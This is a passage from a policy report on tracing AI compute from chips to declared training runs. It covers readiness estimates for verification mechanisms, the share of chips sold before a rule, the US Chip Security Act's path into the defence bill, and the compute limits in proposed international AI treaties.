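| Design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Yes | Sampled updates | Operations in the declared run | The cluster, but not each chip | Yes |
| Training Witnesses | Yes | Sampled updates | Estimate from the recorded updates | – | Yes |
| FlashProve | – | – | – | – | That they produced a reply |
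| Analysis of starting weights | – | – | – | Chip family, at the start only | – |

Converting the compute column's operations into the compute balance's chip-hours requires a utilisation figure. A proof of every update would be valid at any utilisation, so the developer could still hide chip-hours by understating utilisation. Timing the records as they arrive would show how long each update took, but not whether the chips were also doing other work.

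None of the methods in the table records the serial numbers of the chips that did the training. Shavit's chip logs could supply them, because a fingerprint from a registered chip's memory would have to match the weights at some point in the certified run.

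## How long deployment would take and who is moving

A cloud provider could hand over its billing records now, but proof that a particular cluster trained a leading model may be years away. How soon compute could be traced all the way from chips to declared training runs depends partly on research, but also on how many chips people buy in the meantime and whether anyone with the power to demand the records does so.

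### Estimates of readiness

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each mechanism would take to design and introduce. They assumed that governments would be as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they called very optimistic, and they had low confidence in most of the figures. Ansari rated the state of the technology in April 2026, regardless of what governments might want. Ansari's "near-term" rating means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "needs R&D" means that it has no working prototype. Baker and colleagues gave no dates but listed problems that researchers must solve first. Their list covers only chips, network taps and sensors, so the last column has gaps.

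| Mechanism | Scher and Thiergart: time needed | Ansari: state of the technology | Baker and colleagues: work to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections that count chips | Under 1 year | Deployable | – |
| Chip registry | Under 1 year | Near-term | – |
| Location from timed replies | 2–4 years | Near-term in software, needs R&D in hardware | – |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Near-term outside the chip, speculative on it | – |
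| Recognising workloads from outside | Under 2 years | Deployable if the operator is honest, otherwise near-term | Design sensors and predict a workload's power use |
| Compute accounting | Under 1 year | Billing records deployable | Estimate the best achievable utilisation |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | 1–5 years | Needs R&D | Detect forged code and data, build computers that both sides trust |
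| Guarantee processor beside the chip | 2–5 years | Needs R&D | Show that traffic matches only the declared workload |
| Metering or certificates on the chip | About 3–5 years | Needs R&D for 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread | Check disguised code, compare scanned chips with their designs |

The location estimates differ mainly because they assume different opponents. Scher and Thiergart want a system that would work against a hostile state, but doubt that existing chips protect their private keys well enough. They think better hardware would take at least two years. Ansari's near-term rating is for software that times replies from existing chips. Ansari thinks that current techniques, such as signed firmware, could in principle stop companies that only want to avoid fees or paperwork. Well-funded criminals could use commercial equipment to attack individual chips, and a state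 could take chips apart in a laboratory. Regulators might therefore be able to track a reseller's chips several years before they could track a rival government's.

The estimate of under a year for compute accounting looks too low. Scher and Thiergart relied on then-unpublished work by Baker and colleagues. When that work appeared in 2025, it still listed utilisation and forged code as open problems, and later experiments with power meters support the more cautious view. Companies could start adding up chip-hours within a year, but a verifier would not yet have a reliable way to catch a false total.

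Limits on data links could be deployed faster than any other technical option in the table. A data centre would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links could carry a chatbot's text but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. Inspectors could check the wiring with cameras, without seeing any code. The limits would reduce the number of chip-hours that could belong to a hidden training run, though they wouldn't link a chip to a model. Ansari is less hopeful and cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between sites.

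Ansari judged that proof of training had no working prototype. Training Witnesses has since provided one for small models, but the longer estimates still look reasonable for the largest models, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to need 36 months.

Governments can also make up for immature technology by allowing more access. Scher and Thiergart point out that an inspector who can read all the code on a cluster doesn't need a guarantee processor to classify the workload. A government that refused such access would have to wait for the technology to mature.

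### Chips sold before the rule

On-chip metering would take the longest to deploy. If work started in December 2026, it would reach widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, based on Ansari's figures. At least half of that time is for new chips to spread, because a rule about new chips would not affect those already in use.

Suppose the world's installed compute grows by a factor *g* each year. If owners keep all their old chips, the chips sold before a rule took effect make up this share of the total after *n* years:

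share = 1 / *g*^*n*

Ansari's figures imply that leading training runs have grown about fourfold a year. The installed stock of chips may grow more slowly, because developers can also enlarge a run by using more of the chips they already have or running them longer. The table therefore includes lower growth rates.

| Years after the rule | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
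| 2 | 25% | 11% | 6% |
| 3 | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 6% | 1% | 0.4% |

Scher and Thiergart say that new chips take more than a year to become a large share of the stock, while Ansari's source allows four years for them to spread widely enough. Both figures are consistent with a stock that doubles every year, because new chips would then make up half of it after one year and 94% after four. Which figure to use depends on how much old compute a verifier can tolerate.

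The share falls quickly, but the old chips can still do as much work as before. Take 10,000 unregistered chips that each deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is 40% of the example chip's peak speed. In 100 days they perform

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 3.5 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, however small a share of the world's compute the chips made up. If the chips failed at the rate Avellar and Grunewald found in a US supercomputing centre, more than 9,800 of the 10,000 would still work after four years. Better algorithms would make them more useful over that time.

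Enough chips have unknown owners to make this a practical concern. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million belong to owners in China, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million, 1% of which would be enough for the 10,000-chip cluster.

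A government could shorten the wait by adding devices to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a separate processor, sealed in an enclosure with a chip to report its location, would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Cankaya's target for fitting taps to existing data centres is weeks or months. But someone has to find a chip before fitting anything to it, so these methods would help most with chips whose owners cooperate.

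### The Chip Security Act

The most advanced attempt to require part of this tracing by law is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025. It would make the US Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported from the US or transferred within or between foreign countries. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip to a country such as China.

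The Chip Security Act would allow less technical methods as well as a device inside the chip. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lists periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site as one permitted mechanism. The Commerce Department can choose this instead of timed replies from the chip. Companies' statements about their own chips could also qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

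This flexibility may have helped the bill pass in committee by 42 votes to 0. ZDNet Korea (2026) described the bill as light regulation because it does not require location tracking or a remote off-switch, and it counts some existing business practices as security mechanisms. The commerce secretary could also, after consulting other departments, waive parts of the bill to protect American competitiveness.

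The committee's version has a slow timetable:

- **Within one year of enactment:** the department must require a first mechanism, using techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. It must also require reports when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering.
- **Within two years:** the department must assess stronger mechanisms.
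- **Up to two years after that assessment:** it may require them.

If the bill became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones not until December 2030. Rehman notes that the original bill allowed 180 days for the first step. If the stock of chips tripled every year and nobody complied early, the stock sold before the deadline would be about three-quarters larger with a one-year deadline than with a 180-day one.

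Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. The alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case support this objection. The department could solve this by ordering random visits. Another weakness is that the bill lets the department keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user, but doesn't require it to. That record would be the start of a chip registry. Without it, the law might produce thousands of separate checks that nobody could combine.

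The record would still leave out a large part of the chip stock. On a plain reading, the bill doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, and it covers a chip already abroad only if someone moves or resells it. It also doesn't affect chips that China makes for itself.

### "Potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who worked with Nvidia on the technical questions, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this," but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this, according to Newsroom America.

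Foster's account is weak evidence by itself, because he wants the bill to pass and nobody has published a record of the conversation. Nvidia's actions are better evidence. It requires foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, so it can hardly maintain that all tracking is infeasible. The trade group may still be right that nobody has tested the system against an owner who tries to fake a location. The bill requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", so it doesn't depend on resolving that question.

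### From committee to the defence bill

Supporters tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy law that Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November 2026 the Senate's version included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

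Political events then added to the pressure. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that bipartisan support for export controls grew after a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The New York Times had reported that US intelligence officials believed she was a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. Democrats also won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and Hakeem Jeffries, due to become House speaker in January, supports the chip measures.

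Senator Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for including chip measures in the defence bill on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The journalist Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with private negotiations, reported that his was the last approval needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the final bill with few changes.

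In early December 2026 the act was therefore likely to become law, but congressional leaders had not released the final text and both houses still had to pass it. A late change is possible, since Nvidia led lobbying that removed a different chip measure from the previous year's defence bill. The final text may also differ from the committee's version on deadlines or permitted mechanisms.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. That would be much closer to the licensing Petrie and colleagues propose.

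### What proposed treaties would limit

The Chip Security Act would give one government information about its own exports, but a treaty would have to give rivals information about each other. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a registry of chip locations, which would begin the chain from chips to declared training runs. Only four include cryptographic proof of training and only three include rerunning declared workloads, the steps that would complete the chain.

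Four of the eight proposals give numerical limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, would ban those above 10²⁴ FLOP. Two other 2025 proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, would set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP but also limit a cluster's computing speed.

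The last column of the table shows roughly how many example chips could break each proposal's limits. For the first two proposals, this is the number that would reach the ban threshold in 100 days at 40% utilisation. For the others, it is the number whose combined peak speed equals the speed limit.

| Proposal | Ban on total training (FLOP) | Limit on cluster speed (FLOP per second) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Chips that could break the limits |
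|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10²⁵ | – | – | 2,900 |
| November 2025 draft | 10²⁴ | – | 10²² | 290 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ | 100,000 |

Almost every proposal in the table would treat the 30,000-chip example cluster differently. The first two would ban its 90-day run of 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would allow a run of that size with a licence, but the cluster's speed would be about three times the proposal's limit. *Keep the Future Human* would allow both the run and the cluster, with a licence.

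A lower limit also means that inspectors have to find smaller hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100s, if nobody tries to hide them. They base this on one study, in which software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if its owner hides it.

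By this measure, the speed limit in *Keep the Future Human* is the easiest to enforce, and the ban in the November 2025 draft is the hardest. But a high limit becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP run with 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over six years. A treaty that started with the easier limit might therefore end up with the harder one.

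The draft agreement tries to solve the problem by keeping nearly all chips in inspected buildings. It would ban groups of more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, so the agreement could begin before on-chip certificates existed. Countries would use their intelligence agencies, sales records and short-notice inspections to find chips outside these facilities.

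The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would ban new training runs on the scale of models that companies have already released. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The agreement would not ban the use of existing models, but developers would have to give up training larger ones. The institute says the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist and proposes building up to it in stages.

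### The White House accord and the talks with China

Governments and companies made some promises in September 2026, but none would clearly link chips to declared training runs. President Trump and six technology companies, including Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported terms don't include a record of chips or chip-hours. Lifland's proposal depends on an external auditor, so the accord's auditor could be useful if the companies agreed to open their compute records. However, a company can withdraw from a voluntary accord when its records become embarrassing.

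Axios reported that the United States and China agreed the same month to hold regular talks on AI, and the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. The talks could eventually lead to a shared list of large clusters or a joint test of network taps. The incident channel doesn't require either country to disclose how its chips are being used before an incident occurs.

### Who would gain from the records

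Chipmakers could benefit from tracing. US export controls block sales to whole countries, including sales for harmless uses. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could verify how buyers used exported chips, they might replace some of these bans with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. Nvidia, which has told investors to expect no revenue from China, would welcome such a change. However, Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act, in the same defence package, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, so tracing would not reopen that market soon.

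Chipmakers also risk losing customers who don't want an American company or agency to know where their chips are. A law that covers both Nvidia and AMD keeps either from losing these sales to the other, but both could still lose them to Huawei. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire because they push the rival country to develop its own chips faster. Nvidia accepted compulsory tracking for some customers three days before its chief executive faced the Senate, which suggests that political pressure mattered more than the prospect of extra sales.

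Cloud providers already have most of the records, so much of their cost would come from losing customers. A customer who dislikes the questions can move to a provider in a country with looser rules. But providers are more afraid of losing their supply of chips, which both Nvidia's partner scheme and the November export rule can limit. This pressure works only while providers have no good alternative to American hardware.

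Developers have less reason to move first. A company that published its chip-hours would reveal something about its plans to competitors and get no assurance about theirs in return. Baker and colleagues note that AI companies have already fallen short of some voluntary safety commitments, and attribute this partly to competition. Developers would gain more from a rule that applied to all of them, because each could then check that its rivals were also complying.

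Governments have more reason to build some links than others. The United States is building the first link because it strongly wants to know where exported chips are. It has less reason to certify which workload produced which model, unless it wants to regulate its own developers or reach an agreement with China. China gains little from a registry that only American officials can read, and is unlikely to add its own chips to one without getting comparable information in return.

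Countries that import chips also worry that a foreign regulator with an off-switch would have power over their economies. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable, and some governments already see proposals to control compute as American protectionism. Shared approval of shutdowns would help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. A registry or an audit without an off-switch would be easier for these countries to accept.

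Delay makes an agreement harder if more countries learn to make advanced chips in the meantime. Ansari's sources disagree about how soon this will happen. One describes China as generations behind in important manufacturing tools, while another says its chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. If the second is right and on-chip metering takes until the 2030s to spread, American companies and their suppliers might have lost control of the market by then.

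A crisis could change these incentives quickly. Baker and colleagues point to the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks as times when governments cooperated fast, even across rivalries. But Scher and Thiergart's estimates already assume that level of determination, so a crisis would get the work started without making it faster than they estimate. Governments could have inspectors and a registry working within a year, but might then wait several more years for guarantee processors and computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart therefore want research on these to begin early. Baker and colleagues suggest that government research agencies and philanthropists could fund the work and that companies could volunteer for pilot programmes, both of which could start before a treaty.
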